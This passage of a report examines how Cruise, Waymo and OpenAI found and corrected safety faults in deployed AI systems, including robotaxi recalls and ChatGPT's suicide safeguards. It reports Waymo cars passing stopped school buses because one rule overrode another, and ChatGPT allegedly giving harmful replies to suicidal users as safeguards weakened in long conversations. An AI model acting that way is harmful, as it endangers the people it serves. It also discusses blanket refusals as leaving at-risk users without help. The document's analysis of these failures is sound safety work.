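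The incomplete disclosure mattered for safety as well as for trust. Officials who knew only about the first impact had no reason to ask about the pullover, the part of the accident that Cruise could most easily prevent from happening again. On 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams raised the possibility of taking the fleet off the road, but the chief executive and chief operating officer refused.

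The driverless cars stayed in service for more than three weeks. The DMV suspended Cruise's permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the pullover, and Cruise paused its entire driverless fleet two days later. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive later resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its employees.

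### The recall of 950 driverless systems

In the US, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, with a plan to correct it. NHTSA does not approve new vehicle systems in advance, so it depends on recalls and investigations to deal with defects that appear in use.

In a software recall, the company sends out a new version, sometimes before it files the recall notice. The owner does not have to take the car to a workshop. The notice is still useful because it puts the defect, the number of affected vehicles and the company's account of events on the public record, and gives regulators a specific claim to check.

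Cruise filed its notice on 2 November 2023, covering 950 driverless systems. It had changed the collision detection software and said the new version would have kept the car stationary in the October accident. The notice does not explain how the new version distinguishes a frontal impact from a side impact.

Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out how often the problem might recur. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between 5% and 39%, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem.

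A larger fleet would encounter it regularly. In late 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. If they had shared the defect, Cruise's estimate would have implied a collision of this kind every 5 to 50 weeks.

Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before returning those cars to service. But NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had ceased business operations by January 2025, so there was little chance to see whether the remedy worked in practice. The shutdown also led NHTSA to close its broader investigation into whether the cars took enough care around pedestrians. Cruise had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved a collision.

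### Waymo's rule against blocking buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on an arm that swings out from the side. Other drivers have to stop while the bus displays them, because children may be crossing the road. In 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus but then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the reason in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. The software could determine that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and then move the car out of the way even though the school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

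The rule is sensible when a city bus is trying to leave a stop, but it is dangerous beside a school bus when other vehicles must stay still. The software gave the rule priority over waiting.

Waymo had used the rule for some time when a software release changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The release was dated 20 August 2025 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that, the software sometimes wrongly concluded that a car was obstructing a bus, which made the old rule dangerous even though the change was to another part of the system.

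Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October its engineers analysed a rise in the number of cars passing school buses and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to make an urgent correction, which it installed gradually between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over waiting for a school bus.

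The August release may not explain every violation. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in that city since May, so at least one occurred before the release. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, but the school districts in Atlanta and Austin had together counted 25 violations by late November. Some of the other violations may have had different causes, and some may not have led to a citation.

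### Local television, bus cameras and federal investigators

Waymo says its own monitoring identified the 22 September case. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for the Atlanta incident that attracted NHTSA's attention, so the two cases may be the same event. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast a video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus.

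NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to a media report. Because Waymo's cars covered so many miles each week, the agency thought there had probably been earlier incidents. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, but the company's chronology doesn't show whether they would have acted as quickly without the publicity.

Most of the detailed evidence came from Austin, where school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. By 20 November, the school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

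Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to see the cars. Austin's count may be higher only because cameras miss fewer violations than bystanders do, so it does not show that Waymo's cars drove worse there.

The investigation also put pressure on Waymo to make the correction public. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at school hours, developed a suitable correction and would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December, more than three weeks after the last of 3,067 vehicles received the update.

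### Violations after the update

The first signs that the correction was incomplete are hard to interpret. The Washington Times reported the school district's complaint that five of its 19 cases happened after Waymo told the district about the update. But Waymo was releasing the update in stages, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software.

Another violation had occurred by 1 December, and that explanation could not account for it because every car had received the update by 17 November. The district published its videos after this 20th case, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Four days later, Waymo announced that it would file a recall, but said the update had already made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses.

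The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the clearest account of a later failure, in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and stopped. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

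The software had stopped the car correctly, so this error differed from the one in the recall. Waymo relied on a remote assistant to see the signals and answer accurately, much as Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise a fault. The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant was wrong. A bad view, a delayed image and carelessness would each need a different correction.

This incident also shows that waiting for a remote assistant isn't always enough. If Cruise's car had waited for one, the assistant might have seen the woman and kept the car still. The car in Austin did wait, but it drove on because the assistant gave it a mistaken answer.

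If an assistant wrongly answers "yes", the car waits longer than necessary, but a wrong "no" can send it towards children. Waymo could therefore require stronger evidence for a "no", such as agreement between two people or confirmation from the car's own sensors. This would delay some cars at parked buses, which could increase congestion.

Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles driven by people. But whether Waymo's cars are better than human drivers, as the company claims, also depends on how many stopped buses each group encountered. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse, though the article does not show his calculation.

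### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into Waymo's school-bus remedy to investigate whether the earlier recall had corrected the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) adds that the agency will look for the causes of these later incidents.

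Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The update could have made incidents less frequent even if most of them came after it, because NHTSA is counting over a much longer period after the update than before it. If there were 12 incidents in the eight weeks before the update and 15 in the 50 weeks after it, the weekly rate would have fallen by 80%, from 1.5 to 0.3. A larger fleet, or more people watching for violations, could also raise the later count.

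Even if the rate fell, the remedy could still be inadequate. If any of the later cars drove on to avoid blocking the bus, the original defect remains. If any drove on because remote staff gave wrong answers, the update may have worked as intended but left another cause of the same danger.

Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging. The Las Vegas Review-Journal put the earlier rate in Austin at about 1.5 violations a week, or six in four school weeks. At that rate, the chance of a month of school with no violations would be only about 0.2%. However, the months since March include the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and acts on it. Waymo's reply also suggests that citations continued for several months after the November update.

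A better test would record every encounter with a school bus that has its signals on and measure how often the car leaves too early. Waymo could track that rate across software versions as a safety performance indicator and separate the failures by cause. Its cars already record what their sensors detect, so Waymo is much better placed to do this than a school district. Independent checks against bus camera footage would show whether Waymo's count was complete.

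### A good average and a specific danger

Waymo defends its cars by citing their overall crash record. In December 2025 it claimed that they had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. NPR noted that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by November 2026 Waymo was claiming a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes with any injury.

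The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put more cars on the road. Given these findings, an average mile in a Waymo is probably safer than one with a human driver.

But a low average crash rate is weak evidence of how robotaxis handle a rare situation such as a stopped school bus. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour, so those violations had no effect on its crash statistics. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* describes a CNN analysis that found hundreds of alleged dangerous manoeuvres by robotaxis, including driving into oncoming traffic and ignoring emergency road closures. Waymo called the problems it was working on largely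 isolated. Such a count can reveal hazards that a crash rate misses, even without the mileage needed to calculate how often they occur.

Koopman points out that if the school-bus problem was new in autumn 2025, the miles before then were driven with different software. A company can therefore have an excellent record over 100 million miles and still introduce a fault in its latest release.

One of Koopman's readers objected that a car with fewer deaths and injuries overall might be worth having even if it is worse in a few rare cases. That is a good argument against withdrawing robotaxis altogether, but a much weaker one for leaving a known fault in place, since a company may be able to correct the fault, or avoid the situation where it occurs, and keep most of the benefit.

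### Limiting where the cars may drive

When Waymo could not correct a fault immediately, it sometimes kept its cars away from the places where the fault mattered. A company can do this within hours because it doesn't require changing the driving software. The table compares three of Waymo's recalls.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the recall filing | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 | 11 April 2026 |
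| Interim limit | None; Waymo declined to stop at school hours in Austin | No driving where and when flooding was likely | Freeway restrictions in April and again in May |
| Software remedy | Complete on 17 November 2025 | Still in development in May 2026 | Complete on 29 June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Later problems | Further violations, including January 2026 | Service pauses in Georgia and Texas in May | Cars entered a closed work zone in November |

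The flooding recall began with an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at risk of flooding.

Such a limit works only if the company can predict where the danger will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restrictions had evidently been too narrow or relied on inadequate forecasts.

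Freeways are easier to identify on a map, but Waymo had trouble deciding when its cars could safely return to them. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

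In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the problem arose because cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. As with the school buses, one safety rule could override another that mattered more. New software improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities and made cars slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone.

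Waymo began the update on 16 June and started returning cars to freeways nine days later. On 5 November, three of them entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

The DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all California freeways on 11 November. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

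The earlier restrictions ended when Waymo judged its own corrections sufficient, but this time Waymo has to show the DMV that its corrections work. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeways could change routes, trip lengths and fares, so Waymo has a commercial reason to want to resume freeway rides early. An outside regulator is a useful check on that incentive if it asks for evidence from varied construction zones rather than accepting only a simulation of the November incidents.

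### Austin's request to stop at school hours

In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stay off the road while children were travelling to and from school. The request covered 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., just over eight hours a day (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). Waymo refused, and the district's police chief said that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (quoted in Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*, 2025).

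Waymo had some good reasons to continue. Nobody had been hurt, and Waymo said its pedestrian-detection sensors worked fully while its cars were passing buses. A suspension would also have moved some passengers into cars with human drivers. If Waymo's figures are right, human drivers have about 12 times as many crashes that injure pedestrians. The January video showed that human drivers pass school buses too. By the time of the district's letter of 20 November, Waymo also believed it had corrected the fault.

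The district had reason to doubt this, because it had recorded violations after Waymo told it about the update. A child who trusts the bus's signals may step into the road without looking, so a clean record over a few months offers limited reassurance. The district's request was also temporary and limited to certain hours. Waymo's later freeway restrictions show that it was willing to give up some service while it investigated a fault.

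Waymo could have taken a less drastic step than a full suspension. Koopman suggests using bus-tracking software to avoid school buses, or putting safety drivers in the cars. Keeping the cars away from school buses protects children but produces no evidence about whether the remedy works. Safety drivers would let Waymo test the remedy around buses, because they could brake if the software tried to move too early.

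The test need not have taken long. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week in Austin, two school weeks without one would happen only about 5% of the time, assuming the cars met as many buses as before. Two weeks without a violation would not have ruled out rarer failures. Waymo would have had to pay drivers for a few weeks in one city, a modest cost compared with the possible injury of a child.

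On balance, Waymo should have accepted some restriction at school hours until it had that evidence. The 12 January incident happened during the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid. A safety driver could have seen the stop arms directly and kept the car where it was, regardless of the answer from Michigan.

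## Chatbot safeguards for users at risk of suicide

Many people confide in chatbots, and some of them are thinking about suicide. ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot, had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI built safeguards to recognise users in danger and direct them to help, but in August 2025 it acknowledged that these could weaken in long conversations. OpenAI's corrections are much harder to judge than Waymo's, because Waymo can check whether its cars waited for a school bus, while OpenAI has the text of a conversation but seldom learns what happened to the person afterwards.

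### The layers of protection

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several layers of safeguards. The first is the model that writes ChatGPT's replies. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, acknowledge the user's feelings and steer the user towards help.

As a second layer of protection, classifiers score text for signs of danger, and the system blocks replies they flag as breaking the safety rules. ChatGPT also refers people who express suicidal intent to the 988 crisis line in the US, Samaritans in the UK and a directory of helplines elsewhere.

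The last layer is human review. In August 2025, a small team at OpenAI read conversations only when a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else. The team could ban the user, and OpenAI could inform the police if the threat was imminent. OpenAI did not report self-harm cases to the police because it considered these conversations uniquely private. It has since added human review of some self-harm cases to decide whether to alert a parent or a chosen contact.

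Reviewers see a conversation only if software has flagged it, so a classifier that misses the danger also prevents human review. OpenAI reported that when its system failed to block a reply, it was usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. The company was adjusting the thresholds to reduce these failures.

### Why long conversations are harder

The design depended on the assumption that ChatGPT would respond as safely after hundreds of messages as it did in a short exchange. OpenAI wrote that it had learned over time that this was not always true. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but "after many messages over a long period of time" it might give an answer that its training should have prevented.

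A model bases each reply on the conversation so far. As the conversation grows, the tone and content of earlier messages probably influence the next reply more, and OpenAI says that parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

Longer conversations would carry more risk even if safeguards did not weaken as they went on. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, a conversation of ten replies has a 1% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply, while a conversation of 1,000 replies has a 63% chance. Testing with short exchanges would find 99.9% of replies safe in both cases. Few people talk to a chatbot for months about wanting to die, but those who do face most of this risk.

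The model could also miss signs of risk when a user started a new chat. A question that looks harmless by itself can be alarming if the same person expressed suicidal intent the day before.

An independent test published that same month could not have found either weakness, because it asked each question on its own and measured only first replies, not those late in a long conversation. Researchers at RAND had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then asked ChatGPT and two rival chatbots, Claude and Gemini, each question 100 times. None of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk.

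### What the lawsuits allege and what OpenAI admits

OpenAI published its August statement on the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company. Fortune (2025) reported that he first asked ChatGPT for help with homework and later wrote about his mental health. The family alleges that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and that it gave him harmful information. By their count, he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also say that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content.

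If the last figure is right, detection worked and the failure came afterwards. A lower threshold would have done little for a user the software had already flagged hundreds of times. He needed the flags to trigger some action, such as a different kind of reply or a person reading the conversation.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the family quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

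Both accounts could be accurate, since ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous replies in between. His earlier suicidal thoughts matter a great deal to the question of what caused his death, but much less to whether the safeguard worked, because OpenAI had built it for people who have such thoughts.

OpenAI has admitted to less than it is accused of. It has acknowledged the weakening of safeguards in long conversations, the classifier's errors and, in *Optimizing ChatGPT*, that GPT-4o had in rare instances failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. OpenAI did not concede in any of these statements that the failures caused a death.

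In November 2025 the New York Times reported that it had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Like the lawsuits, these cases show what can happen but not how often. Lawsuits can also bring out complete transcripts and internal records that outside researchers could not obtain, which makes them unusually detailed field evidence.

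### The state of the litigation

The courts have so far ruled mostly on procedure. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, combined 12 California cases, including the Raines', for joint management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also paused the cases until the court system assigned them a judge. By August, the assigned judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

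The group had grown to 33 cases by December, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), an article from the local news site Focal News. Schulman still has to address whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI calls it a service. If the court agrees, the plaintiffs cannot use strict product liability, under which a maker can be responsible for a defect even if it was not careless.

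An earlier case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, offers limited guidance because the parties settled before the court could decide whether the app's design was defective. A federal judge in Florida had let the claims proceed in 2025. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling, which treated the app as a product for claims about its design but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, says it is still an open question whether such apps are products.

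A related federal case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026 a judge ruled that a state-court suit by his mother's estate was not reason enough to dismiss the federal suit by Soelberg's estate (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). The judge did not address whether the allegations were true.

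State governments have taken a different approach. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, particularly to parents. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) likewise describes a challenge to how the company marketed and designed ChatGPT. These allegations are also unproven so far. The state cases may depend less on what caused one person's death than on what OpenAI knew when it made its claims, so they could make internal test results public.

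### What a million users a week can show

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that this equals 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

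The company warns that these estimates may change materially, and that finding enough of the dangerous conversations means accepting some false positives. If 0.15% is the share of users the software flags, the same 1.2 million flags could result from very different numbers of people at risk. There might be 800,000 people at risk, with the software finding 80% of them and flagging about 560,000 other users by mistake. Or there might be 2.4 million, with the software finding half of them and flagging no one by mistake.

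Even a perfect count would show only how many people brought suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, not how many of them the chatbot harmed, how many it helped, or how many would have felt the same without it. Adding up the weekly figures would not give a yearly total either, because some people appear in many weeks.

Deaths among users are also hard to interpret. Based on World Health Organization figures, about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, 81,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, the difference would be about 800 deaths a year, a large number of people but far too few to notice in the total. Only a comparison of similar groups could detect such an effect.

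### Tests over long conversations

OpenAI's first correction was to retrain the model and test it on harder material. Its October 2025 post gives these results for conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in real use | GPT-5 as of 15 August | An estimated 65% fewer that broke its guidelines |
| More than 1,000 difficult test conversations, scored by software | Previous GPT-5 | 91% met the guidelines, up from 77% |
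| Clinicians' ratings (n = 630) | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| Difficult long conversations | No figure given | More than 95% reliable |

All four results point the same way, but OpenAI wrote the guidelines, selected the conversations and did all the scoring except the clinicians' ratings. It chose the test cases because they were likely to cause failures, so a 9% failure rate on them does not imply 9% in ordinary use. The post doesn't give the rate in ordinary use, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. With more than a million people a week in such conversations, the number of failures would differ greatly between those two cases.

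In May 2026 OpenAI extended the protection across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a specially trained model that writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only if a serious concern arises. This addresses the case of someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat and then opens another.

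The company reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across several conversations. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean that the rate of safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI's evaluators gave the summaries an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate summary could lead ChatGPT to treat a harmless question with suspicion days later, and the user might not know why. But in ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

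### Routing to other models and withdrawing GPT-4o

In September 2025 OpenAI began transferring some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) quotes the company as saying that these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI makes the transfer even if the user has chosen another model. Like human review, the transfer helps only if the software notices the distress. The 65% reduction in October followed several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much the transfers contributed.

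Withdrawing a model is more drastic. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because many of them complained. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be hundreds of thousands of people.

The clinicians judged GPT-5's replies on suicide to be undesirable about half as often as GPT-4o's, which suggests that the withdrawal made those users safer. However, many of the people who kept choosing GPT-4o had probably become attached to it. Losing a chatbot overnight could distress someone who depends on it emotionally, and a test that compares replies would not detect this.

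### Parental controls

Since September 2025, a parent and a teenager have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts. The parent can set hours when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. The teenager has to agree to the link and can end it, but the parent is notified if they do. OpenAI's February 2026 update mentions "encouraging engagement from families" but gives no numbers, such as the share of teenagers with linked accounts, the number of alerts, or how many alerts proved justified.

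The controls depend on parents knowing there is something to worry about. One of the new lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced the controls. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports the family's allegation that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody alerted his parents. He had used it for years for schoolwork and hobbies. "We were not worried," his father told Focal News. Parents who are not worried have little reason to link accounts, so a correction that relies on them to do so will miss many of the families it was meant for.

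An alert to a parent can also put a child in danger. A teenager's distress may come from violence at home, or from a secret that a parent would punish, and the parent could then be the wrong person to respond. In August 2025 OpenAI was exploring a way for teenagers to name another emergency contact with parental oversight, but that oversight might defeat the purpose in these homes. Reviewers who see signs of abuse need an option other than the standard message to the parent.

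### Estimating a user's age

Protections for minors work only if the company knows which users are minors, and children can give a false date of birth. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out software that estimates whether a user is under 18 from information such as how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active, and the user's stated age. Users classified as minors get stricter rules on sensitive content. An adult misclassified as a minor can restore full access by proving their age, for example with a selfie that an outside company checks.

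A child whom the software mistakes for an adult loses the extra protection, while an adult mistaken for a child has to accept the restrictions or hand over a photograph or identity document. If ChatGPT has 800 million adult users, misjudging 1% of them would affect 8 million people. OpenAI has said that it prefers to treat users as minors when it is unsure of their age, which protects more children but inconveniences more adults. Outsiders need both error rates to judge that choice, preferably broken down by age, because mistaking a 12-year-old for an adult is a more serious error than mistaking a 17-year-old for one.

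Even perfect age estimation would leave most of the known victims without added protection. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, whose deaths were the subject of the first eight cases in the San Francisco group.

### Alerts to a person the user has chosen

For adults, OpenAI added an optional alert in May 2026, described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works as follows:

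1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
3. Trained staff review the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish within an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason and asks them to check in. It contains no quotations from the chat.

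The user can remove or replace the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. This gives the user a much better way to override the system than a teenager has. Choosing the person in advance also reduces the risk that the alert goes to someone dangerous. Arthur Evans, who heads the American Psychological Association, supports the feature because social connection protects people in distress and the user keeps control.

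That control also limits who benefits. People with nobody to name are often among the most isolated, and someone determined to die can delete the contact first. The warning in the second step is fair to the user, but it may lead some people to stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT. An hour may be too long in an emergency. The human review should reduce false alarms, but it means that strangers read very private conversations. OpenAI's announcement contains no results, such as how many users have named a contact or how often the contact reached the person in time.

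### When a refusal helps and when it harms

The simplest safeguard would be to refuse any conversation about suicide. Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor and Brown University professor who took part in the RAND study, told Fortune (2025) that cautious lawyers might want this, but "that's not what we want". He believes far more Americans now turn to chatbots for guidance than to mental health specialists. A refusal could leave some of them with nobody else to ask. It would also turn away bereaved relatives, students and people worried about a friend.

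His objection is compatible with refusing to give dangerous information. A chatbot can decline to provide it and still listen, ask whether the person is safe and encourage them to contact someone. OpenAI uses a similar approach, called safe completions, to train its newer models to refuse the unsafe part of a request and answer as much of the rest as they can.

Mehrotra also points out that a chatbot lacks a doctor's authority. A doctor who believes a patient is at high risk has a duty to intervene, and can even hold the patient for a time against their will. Society accepts this because doctors have training, can examine the patient and answer for their mistakes. A chatbot has only the text, so it may only repeat a telephone number in a conversation that would lead a doctor to act.

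Experts also disagree about individual replies. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether a response was desirable, they agreed 71 to 77% of the time. Some of this disagreement must concern hard cases in which a warmer answer risks encouraging the person and a firmer one risks ending the conversation. No threshold can settle those cases, and OpenAI should publish examples of how it resolves them so that other clinicians can object.

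### Legal duties and outside checks

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, a definition that probably includes ChatGPT, though a court may have to decide. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that they should take a break and that they are not talking to a person. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Since November 2025, New York has similarly required operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help.

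The Californian law requires a protocol but sets no standard for how well it must work in a long conversation. From July 2027, operators will also have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number is a poor measure of safety because it would rise if more users were in distress, if the software flagged more people by mistake, or if it missed fewer of those in danger. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and every crisis referral among those would count towards the total. The law does not require an outside audit.

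Researchers can check some of OpenAI's claims by holding long simulated conversations with ChatGPT, and they should repeat these tests after every major update. But they cannot see the classifiers' decisions or what happens in real use. The hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model could compare its alerts with their own patients' records, but only OpenAI holds the equivalent records for ChatGPT, and it does not know what happened to most users after their conversations.

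Courts can obtain some conversation transcripts. OpenAI submitted Adam Raine's under seal, and in December 2025 his family chose to keep only part of them secret. Independent clinicians could better check the safeguard as a whole by reading a random sample of real conversations with the names removed. The sample would have to include conversations that the classifiers had not flagged, so that the clinicians could see cases the software missed. Since most unflagged conversations have nothing to do with suicide, the clinicians would need to concentrate on long ones and those that came close to the threshold for flagging. OpenAI would also need its users' permission, or a strict legal procedure in its place, since few people expect a stranger to read what they told a chatbot during a crisis.

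## Recording assumptions and approving changes in advance

When OpenAI learned that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, people at risk were already having such conversations, and the company still had to work out what to change. Engineers and regulators have developed ways to do more of this work before release. Leveson's leading indicators pair each assumption with a check and a planned response. A safety case sets out the whole argument that a system is safe enough, so that field evidence can contradict a particular part of it. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker of a medical AI product get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change before making it.

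### From a hazard to an assumption someone can check

Many companies track general warning signs, such as overdue maintenance or small leaks. Leveson argues that decades of work on such measures have achieved little, and that each system needs indicators derived from its own design. NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the Space Shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped predict the accident.

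Her method starts with a hazard and works down to particular things that people do. TCAS, the collision-avoidance device on airliners, illustrates the steps:

1. Name a hazard. TCAS could contribute to pilots losing control of the aircraft.
2. Turn it into a constraint. TCAS must not disrupt pilots during critical phases of flight.
3. Look for ways to break the constraint. An instruction to climb or descend could distract pilots during take-off.
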